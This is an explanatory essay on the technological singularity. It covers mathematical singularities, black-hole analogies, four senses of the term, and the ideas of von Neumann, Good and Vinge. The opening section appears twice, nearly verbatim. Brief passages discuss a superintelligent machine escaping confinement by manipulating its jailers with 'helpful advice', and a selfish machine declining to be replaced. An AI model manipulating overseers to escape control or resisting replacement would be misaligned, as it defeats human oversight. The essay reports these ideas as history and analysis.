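# The technological singularity as a concept: its origin, the Big Bang analogy, and whether the future beyond it is unknowable

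## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and four things futurists mean by it

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history when technological change breaks the continuity of human affairs. In most versions, the cause is machine intelligence. Once computers surpass people at thinking, and therefore at designing computers, events could move too fast for anyone to steer or even follow. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word its present use in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared the coming change with the Big Bang and wrote that "me, you, men, women, love and hate" would become irrelevant.

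Much of the dispute over whether a singularity is coming, or could come, is between people who mean different things by the word. It has a much more exact meaning in mathematics.

### Dividing by zero, and growth that reaches infinity

The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it keeps growing without limit as x gets closer to 0. As x approaches 0 from the negative side, the function falls without limit, through −10, −100 and −1,000. At x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. Mathematicians say that 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. The function is defined and smooth everywhere else.

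A growing quantity can also have a singularity, which occurs at a particular time. Let x be a quantity such as a population or a stock of knowledge, and let its speed of growth depend on its size. The simplest rule is dx/dt = x, where the speed equals the amount. This is exponential growth, like that of a bank account at compound interest, and starting from 1 it gives x = e^t. The amount always doubles every 0.69 units of time. It passes a million just before t = 14 and a billion just before t = 21, but it is finite at every time, so it has no singularity.

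If the rule is instead dx/dt = x², doubling x quadruples its growth rate. This is easiest to solve by tracking 1/x, whose rate of change is −(dx/dt)/x² = −1. So 1/x starts at 1, falls steadily, and reaches zero at t = 1. Therefore x = 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at the time t = 1, just as the function 1/x has one at x = 0.

| t | x if dx/dt = x | x if dx/dt = x² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
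| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. These intervals add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. After t = 1 the formula still gives numbers, such as −1 at t = 2, but a population cannot be negative.

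In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that a literal singularity in machine intelligence would need a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is less dismissive in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He considers a general rule in which the growth rate of x is proportional to x raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, while any power above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time. For example, if x starts at 1 and its growth rate equals x to the power 1.1, it becomes infinite at t = 10. This does not show that real progress follows such a rule. Kurzweil's forecast, the best known, rests on exponential curves, which have no singularity.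 In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity" and describes the word "singularity" as a metaphor.

### The singularity in a black hole and the horizon around it

Physicists run into infinities fairly often, and mostly they take them as a sign that a theory has reached its limits. In the simplest early model of the atom, the nucleus and the electrons were points, so the distance between them could shrink to zero and the attraction grow to infinity. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study describes how physicists concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that atoms contain infinities, and over some decades built quantum theory. The physicist Richard Jones gives another example in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, on the blog Soft Machines. Sam Edwards's theory of polymers treats a long molecule as a worm that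 wiggles at every scale, which produces infinities. Real polymers consist of atoms, so the wiggling stops at the atomic scale, and the theory remains usable at larger scales.

Sandberg applies the same reasoning to history. He argues that a growth model that goes to infinity at some date may fit well until shortly before it, and that the infinity marks roughly where something outside the model, such as a shortage of resources, must take over. He therefore disagrees with critics who dismiss the technological singularity because nothing physical becomes infinite.

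Futurists took their imagery from the singularities in black holes. A black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing, including light, can escape. Its boundary is the event horizon, and no signal from behind it can reach an outside observer. The singularity lies inside the horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime is usually considered singular if some path through it ends, so that an object following the path would reach the end after a finite time by its own clock. If the path is that of a freely falling object or a light ray, physicists call this geodesic incompleteness. They have no definition of a singularity that satisfies everybody, but they agree that it is misleading to picture a very dense lump at the centre. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the singularity is "not actually part of the spacetime",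 so nothing can travel through it.

Density and curvature are finite at the horizon, and a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it. General relativity still works on the other side, so a physicist outside can calculate a good deal about what happens there, but can never receive a report from inside to check the calculation against.

So the horizon hides things that the theory can still describe, whereas the theory breaks down at the singularity. Futurists often confuse the two, understandably, since every ordinary black hole has both and the horizon conceals the singularity. Vinge's 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". The singularity is at the centre, but the horizon blocks the view. The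 writer Kevin Kelly also mixes them in The Technium when he says the curve of machine intelligence resembles a black hole's singularity because nobody can know anything beyond the threshold. Kurzweil has given both accounts at different times. He told Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that the metaphor was "not to a point of infinity, but rather to the event horizon", and added that people can still reason about what lies behind a horizon, even if seeing past it is hard. In 2024 he traced the word to division by zero and to the infinitely dense point in a black hole.

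The mix-up matters because the two images support quite different conclusions about the future.

### Four senses

Futurists and their critics use "the singularity" for at least four claims.

- In the *growth sense*, some measure of progress speeds up without limit or becomes too fast to follow, and Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
- In the *intelligence-explosion sense*, machines that design better machines will leave human intelligence far behind, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965.
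- In the *prediction sense*, people now cannot foresee what happens once minds smarter than theirs drive events; Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, expected progress that is "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".
- In the *meaning sense*, which is Harari's, our concepts no longer apply beyond the point, so that events there are meaningless to us.

The event horizon is a fair analogy for the prediction sense, in which our words would still describe events beyond the singularity but we cannot see those events from here. The mathematical singularity is a better analogy for the meaning sense. If the word "love" does not apply to some future world, then asking how much love that world contains is like asking for the value of 1/x at zero, which is undefined.

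Each of the four senses could be true without the others. For example, several researchers have fitted human population to a curve of the same shape as 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at a definite date, and Sandberg reports that the fit failed only after about 1970. Had the curve held for another few decades, the growth sense would have been true for a while in a world without thinking machines, where human relationships continued as before.

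An intelligence explosion could happen without the rest. Each generation of machines might take twenty years to design its successor, with smaller gains each time, and the process might level off far above human ability, so there would be no runaway growth. If the machines also kept the aims their makers gave them, anyone who knew the makers' values would already know a good deal about the world to come, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*.

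Prediction can fail without any chain of self-improving machines. One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was biotechnology that improves human brains. If a few hundred people with such brains ran the world's governments while the economy grew at 2% a year, nobody now could predict their decisions. But those decisions would be about taxes, wars and marriages, and we would understand them if somebody told us.

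A singularity in the meaning sense, where our concepts fail, could happen without acceleration or superior minds. People of ordinary intelligence might, over thousands of years, rebuild their bodies and memories until they had no sexes and no separate selves. I think this would prevent forecasts in human terms, but forecasts in the vocabulary of physics may survive. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space as an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That could turn out right even if "love" and "me" no longer applied to anything.

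## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and four things futurists mean by it

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technological change breaks the continuity of human affairs. In most versions the cause is machine intelligence. Once computers surpass people at thinking, and so at designing computers, events could move too fast for anyone to control or even follow. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word its present use in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared the coming change with the Big Bang and wrote that "me, you, men, women, love and hate" would become irrelevant.

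Much of the disagreement over whether a singularity is coming is between people who use the word to mean different things. The word has a much more exact meaning in mathematics, so it helps to start there.

### Dividing by zero, and growth that reaches infinity

The function 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0 from the positive side. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. From the negative side it falls without limit, through −10, −100, and −1,000. At x = 0 the function has no value, because no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. Mathematicians say that 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. The function is well behaved everywhere else.

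A growing quantity can also have a singularity, which occurs at a particular date. The speed at which a quantity x grows, such as a population or a stock of knowledge, can depend on how much of it there already is. The simplest rule is dx/dt = x, where the speed equals the amount. This is exponential growth, like that of a bank account at compound interest. Starting from 1 at t = 0, it gives x = e^t, which doubles every 0.69 units of time. The amount passes a million just before t = 14 and a billion just before t = 21, and it is finite at every date.

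If the rule is instead dx/dt = x², doubling the amount quadruples the speed. This equation is easiest to solve by tracking 1/x. The rate of change of 1/x is −(dx/dt)/x², which under this rule is always −1. If x starts at 1, then 1/x also starts at 1, falls steadily, and reaches zero at t = 1. So x = 1/(1 − t), which has the same kind of singularity as the function 1/x, but at the time t = 1.

| t | x if dx/dt = x | x if dx/dt = x² |
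| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. These intervals add up to exactly 1, so infinitely many doublings happen before t = 1. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. After t = 1 the formula still gives values, such as −1 at t = 2, but a population cannot be negative.

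In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that a literal singularity in machine intelligence would need a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is less dismissive in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He considers a general rule in which the growth rate of x is proportional to x raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, while any power above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time. For example, if the growth rate equals x^1.1 and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite at t = 10. Whether real progress follows such a rule is a separate question. Kurzweil's forecast, the best known, rests on exponential curves, which have no singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer*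 (2024), he writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity" and describes the word "singularity" as a metaphor.

### The singularity in a black hole and the horizon around it

Physicists run into infinities fairly often, and mostly they take them as a sign that a theory has reached its limits. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study gives the example of the simplest early model of the atom, which treated the nucleus and the electrons as points, so the distance between them could shrink to zero and the attraction grow to infinity. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over some decades they built quantum theory. *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, gives another example. Sam Edwards's theory of polymers treats a long molecule as a worm that wiggles at every scale, which produces infinities.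 Real polymers consist of atoms, so the wiggling stops at the atomic scale, and the theory can still be used at larger scales.

Sandberg applies the same reasoning to history. He argues that a growth model that reaches infinity at some date may fit well until shortly before then, and that the infinity marks roughly when something outside the model, such as a shortage of resources, must take over. He therefore thinks some critics are wrong to dismiss the technological singularity on the grounds that nothing physical becomes infinite.

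Futurists took their imagery from the singularities in black holes. A black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing can escape, not even light, so no signal from behind its boundary, the event horizon, reaches an outside observer. The singularity lies inside the horizon. By the usual criterion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime is singular if some path through it stops, so that an object following the path would reach its end after a finite time by its own clock. Physicists call this geodesic incompleteness when the path is that of a freely falling object or a light ray, but they have not found a definition that satisfies everybody. The singularity is "not actually part of the spacetime", as the encyclopedia's entry puts it, so nothing can travel through it, and picturing it as a very dense lump at the centre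 is misleading.

Density and curvature are finite at a black hole's horizon, and a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it. General relativity still applies inside, so a physicist outside can calculate a good deal about what happens there, but can never check the results because no information comes back out.

The horizon hides things that the theory can still describe, while at the singularity the description itself fails. Futurists often confuse the two, understandably, since a typical black hole has both and the horizon conceals the singularity. Vinge's 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". The singularity is at the centre, but the horizon is what blocks the view. The writer Kevin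 Kelly makes the same mistake in The Technium when he compares the curve of machine intelligence to a black hole's singularity because nobody can know anything beyond the threshold.

In 2024 Kurzweil traced the word "singularity" to division by zero and to the infinitely dense point in a black hole. But in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told Kelly that the metaphor was "not to a point of infinity, but rather to the event horizon", and added that people can still reason about what lies behind a horizon, even if seeing past it is hard.

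### Four senses

The mix-up matters because the two images support quite different conclusions about the future. Futurists and their critics use "the singularity" to refer to at least four claims.

- In the *growth sense*, some measure of progress speeds up without limit or becomes too fast to follow; Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
- In the *intelligence-explosion sense*, machines that design better machines will leave human intelligence far behind, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965.
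- In the *prediction sense*, people now cannot foresee what happens once minds smarter than theirs drive events; Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, expected progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".
- In the *meaning sense*, which is Harari's, our concepts no longer apply beyond the point, so that events there are meaningless to us.

The event horizon is a fair analogy for the prediction sense, in which our words could describe what happens beyond the singularity but we cannot see it from here. The right analogy for the meaning sense is a mathematical singularity. If the word "love" does not apply in some future world, asking how much love there is in it is like asking for the value of 1/x at zero, where it is undefined.

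Each of the four could be true without the others. In the case of growth, several researchers have fitted human population to a curve shaped like 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at a definite date. Sandberg reports that population departed from the curve after about 1970. If it had stayed on the curve for a few more decades, growth would have become too fast to follow, even in a world without thinking machines where people treated one another as before.

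An intelligence explosion could happen without the rest. Suppose each generation of machines takes twenty years to design its successor, the gains shrink each time, and the process levels off far above human ability, so there is no runaway growth. If the machines also keep the aims their makers gave them, then anyone who knows the makers' values already knows a good deal about the future, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*.

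Prediction can fail without a chain of self-improving machines. Vinge listed biotechnology that improves human brains as one route to superhuman intelligence. If a few hundred people with such brains ran the world's governments while the economy grew at 2% a year, nobody today could predict their decisions. But the decisions would be about taxes, wars and marriages, and we would understand them if somebody told us.

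A singularity in the meaning sense could happen without acceleration or superior minds. People of ordinary intelligence might, over thousands of years, rebuild their bodies and memories until they had no sexes and no separate selves. But if our concepts fail there, it seems that we cannot forecast events there either, so the meaning sense also brings a failure of foresight. That failure is probably only partial, because forecasts in the vocabulary of physics may survive even though forecasts in human terms do not. Bostrom expected a superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, to spread through space as an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That forecast could turn out right even in a world where "love" and "me" no longer applied to anything.

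### How earlier writers sorted the senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, complained that three schools of thought were being mixed into "Singularity paste" in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He separated the schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to put dates on future inventions. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that better-than-human minds will make the future weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep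 Blue would move unless you played as well as it did. The intelligence-explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that smarter minds build still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that this process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

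The core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, out to 2099 means trying to predict what superhuman minds will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. It also means assuming that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The best reason to keep the senses apart is that an argument that establishes one of them at full strength may count against another.

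Sandberg's list is longer, with nine meanings from the literature. The right-hand column below gives the nearest of the four senses.

| Sandberg's meaning | In brief | Nearest sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | exponential or faster technological growth | growth |
| Self-improving technology | better technology speeds up the next technology | growth |
| Intelligence explosion | smarter systems improve themselves in a loop | intelligence explosion |
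| Emergence of superintelligence | smarter-than-human minds appear, by whatever route | intelligence explosion |
| Prediction horizon | the future becomes impossible to predict from here | prediction |
| Phase transition | a shift to new forms of organisation, perhaps posthuman | none exactly |
| Complexity disaster | growing interconnection ends in a crisis | growth |
| Inflexion point | the moment when progress stops accelerating and starts to slow | none |
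| Infinite progress | some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | growth, taken literally |

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, so almost nobody defends the one meaning that matches the mathematics. He reduces the nine meanings to three main groups, the same as Yudkowsky's. He also shows that superintelligence does not require acceleration. If machine ability rises along a straight line while human ability stays constant, machines still overtake us. The change may look sudden, because people notice differences in ability near their own level far more than differences below it.

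In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers instead sorts the meanings of the term by strictness. The loose sense is ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

These lists leave gaps. Transpolitica has an entry for the claim that people will drop to second place, with their fate in the hands of machines as the gorillas' fate is now in ours, but neither Yudkowsky nor Sandberg lists this claim about power separately. The larger gap is the meaning sense, in which our concepts become irrelevant. Sandberg's phase transition comes nearest, but a new form of organisation might be quite intelligible to us. Kurzweil came close in 2005, in a passage Transpolitica quotes, when he wrote that a coming epoch will transform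 "the concepts that we rely on to give meaning to our lives". But transforming a concept is milder than making it irrelevant, and Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds fast enough to keep up.

Yudkowsky did not count a definition as a school of thought unless it came with an argument. The meaning sense would also need one, and the arguments for the other three senses give it little support. A growth curve, a chain of self-improving machines or a forecaster's bad record gives no direct reason to think that words like "me" or "love" will stop applying to anything.

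## How the word came into talk about history, from von Neumann to Vinge

An early hint of the meaning sense appears in the obituary that first linked the word "singularity" with von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing human life. The trend, he wrote, seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

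Ulam put no quotation marks around the sentence and did not record which of the two men used the word "singularity", so he may have chosen it himself while writing. Writers still often quote the sentence as something von Neumann said. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, correctly introduced it as Ulam's paraphrase, but then added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". He repeated the claim in a 2001 interview. Chalmers is more careful and credits Ulam only with describing a conversation.

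The sentence just before it does quote von Neumann directly. He knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, and he worried that people might stop valuing abstract science. He said that present curiosities might cease and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". This idea concerns what people will care about and doesn't depend on fast growth or clever machines. It is much milder than Harari's claim, since it still involves human minds and we can easily understand a world that has lost interest in mathematics. But it does imply that our present concerns could disappear.

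### Two terms from complex analysis

"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and corresponds to a point on a plane. So a variable z can approach 0 from any direction on the plane, not only from the left or right.

The function 1/z becomes infinite whichever way z approaches 0. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole and consider it fairly tame, because multiplying the function by z removes it. No power of z, however high, can remove an essential singularity this way. The standard example is e^(1/z), whose behaviour near 0 depends on the direction of approach.

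| Direction from which z approaches 0 | Size of e^(1/z) at distance 0.1 | Size at distance 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| positive numbers | 22,026 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |
| negative numbers | 0.000045 | about 3.7 × 10^−44 |
| multiples of i | 1 | 1 |

Along other routes to zero, e^(1/z) takes other values. For example, it equals 5 at z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik), where k is any whole number. For k = 1, 10 and 100, these points are about 0.15, 0.016 and 0.0016 from zero, and they get closer as k grows. The same method works for every number except 0, so inside any circle around z = 0, however small, the function takes every value except 0 infinitely many times.

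Nobody knows whether Ulam meant "essential singularity" as the mathematical term or used "essential" in its ordinary sense of "fundamental". In the mathematical sense, the trend of history would not lead to any particular outcome as the point came near, not even to infinity. That sense fits history poorly, because a function behaves this way only when it can approach the point from all over a plane, while dates lie on a line. For example, e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, but it simply shrinks to nothing as z rises to zero through the negative numbers, whereas Ulam was describing progress that speeds up.

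Ulam's use of another term from complex analysis on the next page is a small reason to suspect the technical meaning. Von Neumann knew an enormous amount of history, down to the details of Civil War battles, and Ulam wrote that this knowledge shaped von Neumann's views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation".

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first known. The sum 1 + x + x² + x³ + … is finite only when x lies between −1 and 1, where it equals 1/(1 − x), a formula that also has values elsewhere. A function that is smooth in the sense of complex analysis has at most one smooth extension to a given larger region, so a small piece of the function determines the rest. Extending a trend line on a graph is much less certain, because many curves pass through the same points. A forecaster who continued history analytically would be assuming that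 the past, known well enough, leaves only one possible future.

This is the same formula as in the finite-time blow-up example. Analytic continuation gives it a value beyond the singularity, −1 at x = 2, even though the original sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … is infinite there. That value doesn't help forecast a population.

Ulam reported mixed results from von Neumann's method. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of strategy. This is a friend's recollection, not a scored record, so it is weak evidence about the method. Still, it is an example of a forecaster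 who did well and then failed, even though there were no superhuman minds to make prediction harder.

### The crisis von Neumann expected by 1980

Von Neumann published his own account of where technology was heading, *Can we survive technology?*, in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955 (von Neumann, 1955). He wrote that a crisis would probably develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980, and that "nobody can say" when or how it would end, or what state of affairs would follow. This is close to the conversation that Ulam remembered, and it shows that von Neumann held at least the main idea, whether or not he supplied the word "singularity".

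Von Neumann thought the crisis came from the Earth's limited size. Since the mid-eighteenth century, faster machines had mainly let large undertakings cover more ground rather than finish sooner, because human reaction times and habits determined how long they took. Armies, markets and states grew larger, and this expansion relieved the tensions that technology created. By 1955 there was little room left to expand. Even the larger countries of western Europe had become too small to defend by 1940, and nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone devised a countermeasure.

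Von Neumann also did not think people could escape the crisis by banning the most dangerous inventions, because the sciences behind them are too closely intertwined. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He refused to say whether the crisis would lead to war, calling a firm answer presumptuous.

Von Neumann's explanation assumes that people make the decisions at human speed. Machines that could do the thinking themselves would remove that limit. His 1955 essay did not treat such machines as the cause of the crisis, but I. J. Good did.

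### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good worked on the argument for several years before it reached its famous form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people built a machine good enough to design a better one. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

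Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained how it might begin. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably match a human baby, and with a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed, which is still far from infinitely fast. He guessed the date would be 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

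The most quoted version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which he finished in 1964 and many writers date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
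2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition does not quite justify the third step, because it guarantees a machine that designs better than people do, while the explosion needs one that can design something better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing argument. If people built the first machine, it is no cleverer than the cleverest machine that people can design. A machine that designs better than any person can therefore design one cleverer than itself, and the next machine can do the same by similar reasoning.

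This works only if a cleverer machine is always a better designer, and only while there is room for improvement, which might run out near some physical limit. The argument also doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes, though the word "explosion" suggests that the improvements are large and fast.

Another weak point is the move from what a machine could do to what it will do. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers handles the problem by adding the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a lack of motivation, stops the machines from using their abilities.

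People often leave out the proviso about docility when they quote Good. Chalmers's quotation, for example, stops just before it. Without the proviso, the fifth step gives no reason to expect the last invention to be a good one. The proviso is also strange, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine, so they would need its cooperation before they had any control. Good's 1959 version avoids this problem by having people give the machines a suitable aim beforehand, though he did not explain how.

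Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he did not elaborate. The argument that people could not imagine or predict the result came from science fiction.

### Vinge's singularity, from a rejected story to a NASA symposium

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote fiction about enhanced minds. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee linked to a computer. When Vinge tried to publish a story about a superintelligent human, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it. According to the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), Campbell's letter read "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Chalmers names Campbell's own story "The Last Evolution" (1932) as a forerunner of the intelligence explosion.

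Vinge recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in a column of about 900 words in *Omni* in January 1983. Besides using the black-hole image, he complained that writers like him could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, because intelligences greater than ours would arrive first and the world would pass beyond our understanding. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

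In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided Campbell's objection by leaving the event out. His characters spend it inside "bobbles", devices that isolate them from time, and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. The writer Stewart Brand (1999) describes in *The Singularity* how they piece together the last years of civilization. Innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, and then the record stops. The characters call this moment the Singularity and say that "extrapolation breaks down" there, and that understanding what followed would take new models that are beyond human intelligence. The shrinking intervals resemble finite-time blow-up, but the characters cannot tell whether anything became infinite, or even whether people died or changed into something else. In a 1985 afterword to these stories, Vinge predicted that a real Singularity would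 happen within his readers' lifetimes.

He set out the reasons in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
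- biological improvements to the human intellect.

Most discussion of superhuman intelligence concerned artificial intelligence, but Vinge suspected that improving people with computers would be much easier than building intelligent machines, because the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and thought the internet was progressing fastest of all. He did not think this approach was clearly safer. A reviewer warned him that enhancing individuals would create a sinister elite, and Vinge thought machines built from scratch might be kinder than creatures with our evolutionary past.

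Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better computer hardware, so he based his forecast on its steady improvement. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been promising AI in thirty years for the past thirty, so he also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The uncertainty was larger than that window suggests. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority believed that single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts after the hardware was ready. He conceded that the Singularity might never happen. In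 that case, he wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and progress would end in a comfortable golden age.

Vinge accepted Good's runaway but not his proviso. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be our tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He also thought that locking it up would not work. He asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, which would be only minutes for the jailers, the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge argued that building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable, and that competitors would prefer the more dangerous kind. The prisoner comparison shows why control would be hard, but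 it assumes that the machine wants to get out, as a human prisoner does.

Vinge also differed from von Neumann, who he thought had only "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge the superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He saw that both accounts ended in a situation nobody could foresee, but in his own this was because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. By his definition, the crisis that von Neumann expected by 1980 would have been a singularity only if it had produced a greater-than-human mind.

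Later philosophers mostly kept the idea of superhuman minds but put less weight on the claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher and critic of the singularity idea, describes it as a fundamental discontinuity in history, beyond which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. This definition covers Good's machines and Vinge's first route, but not a world run by people with improved brains. It would still apply if we could foresee exactly what the machines would do.

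## The singularity as growth that runs away

The growth sense of the singularity concerns measurable quantities, such as world population, the price of computing or world economic output, so researchers can test it against data. Its most exact version predicted a singularity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday formula

The date comes from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

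N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. When t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction is zero and N is infinite. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so picking a Friday the 13th was a joke. The paper's subtitle also stated that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

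The formula rests on a guess that cooperation speeds up population growth. Biologists usually assume that growth per head falls as a population gets crowded, because animals compete for food. This gives an S-shaped curve, which fruit flies in milk bottles follow reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so their growth per head might rise with numbers. With the values they fitted, total growth is almost exactly proportional to the square of the population, a rule under which the population becomes infinite at a finite date. Each doubling takes about half the time left before that date.

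They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula and the evidence available in his day to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. The formula works less well for the past, since it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population from the formula | UN estimate | Yearly growth from the formula |
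| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% |
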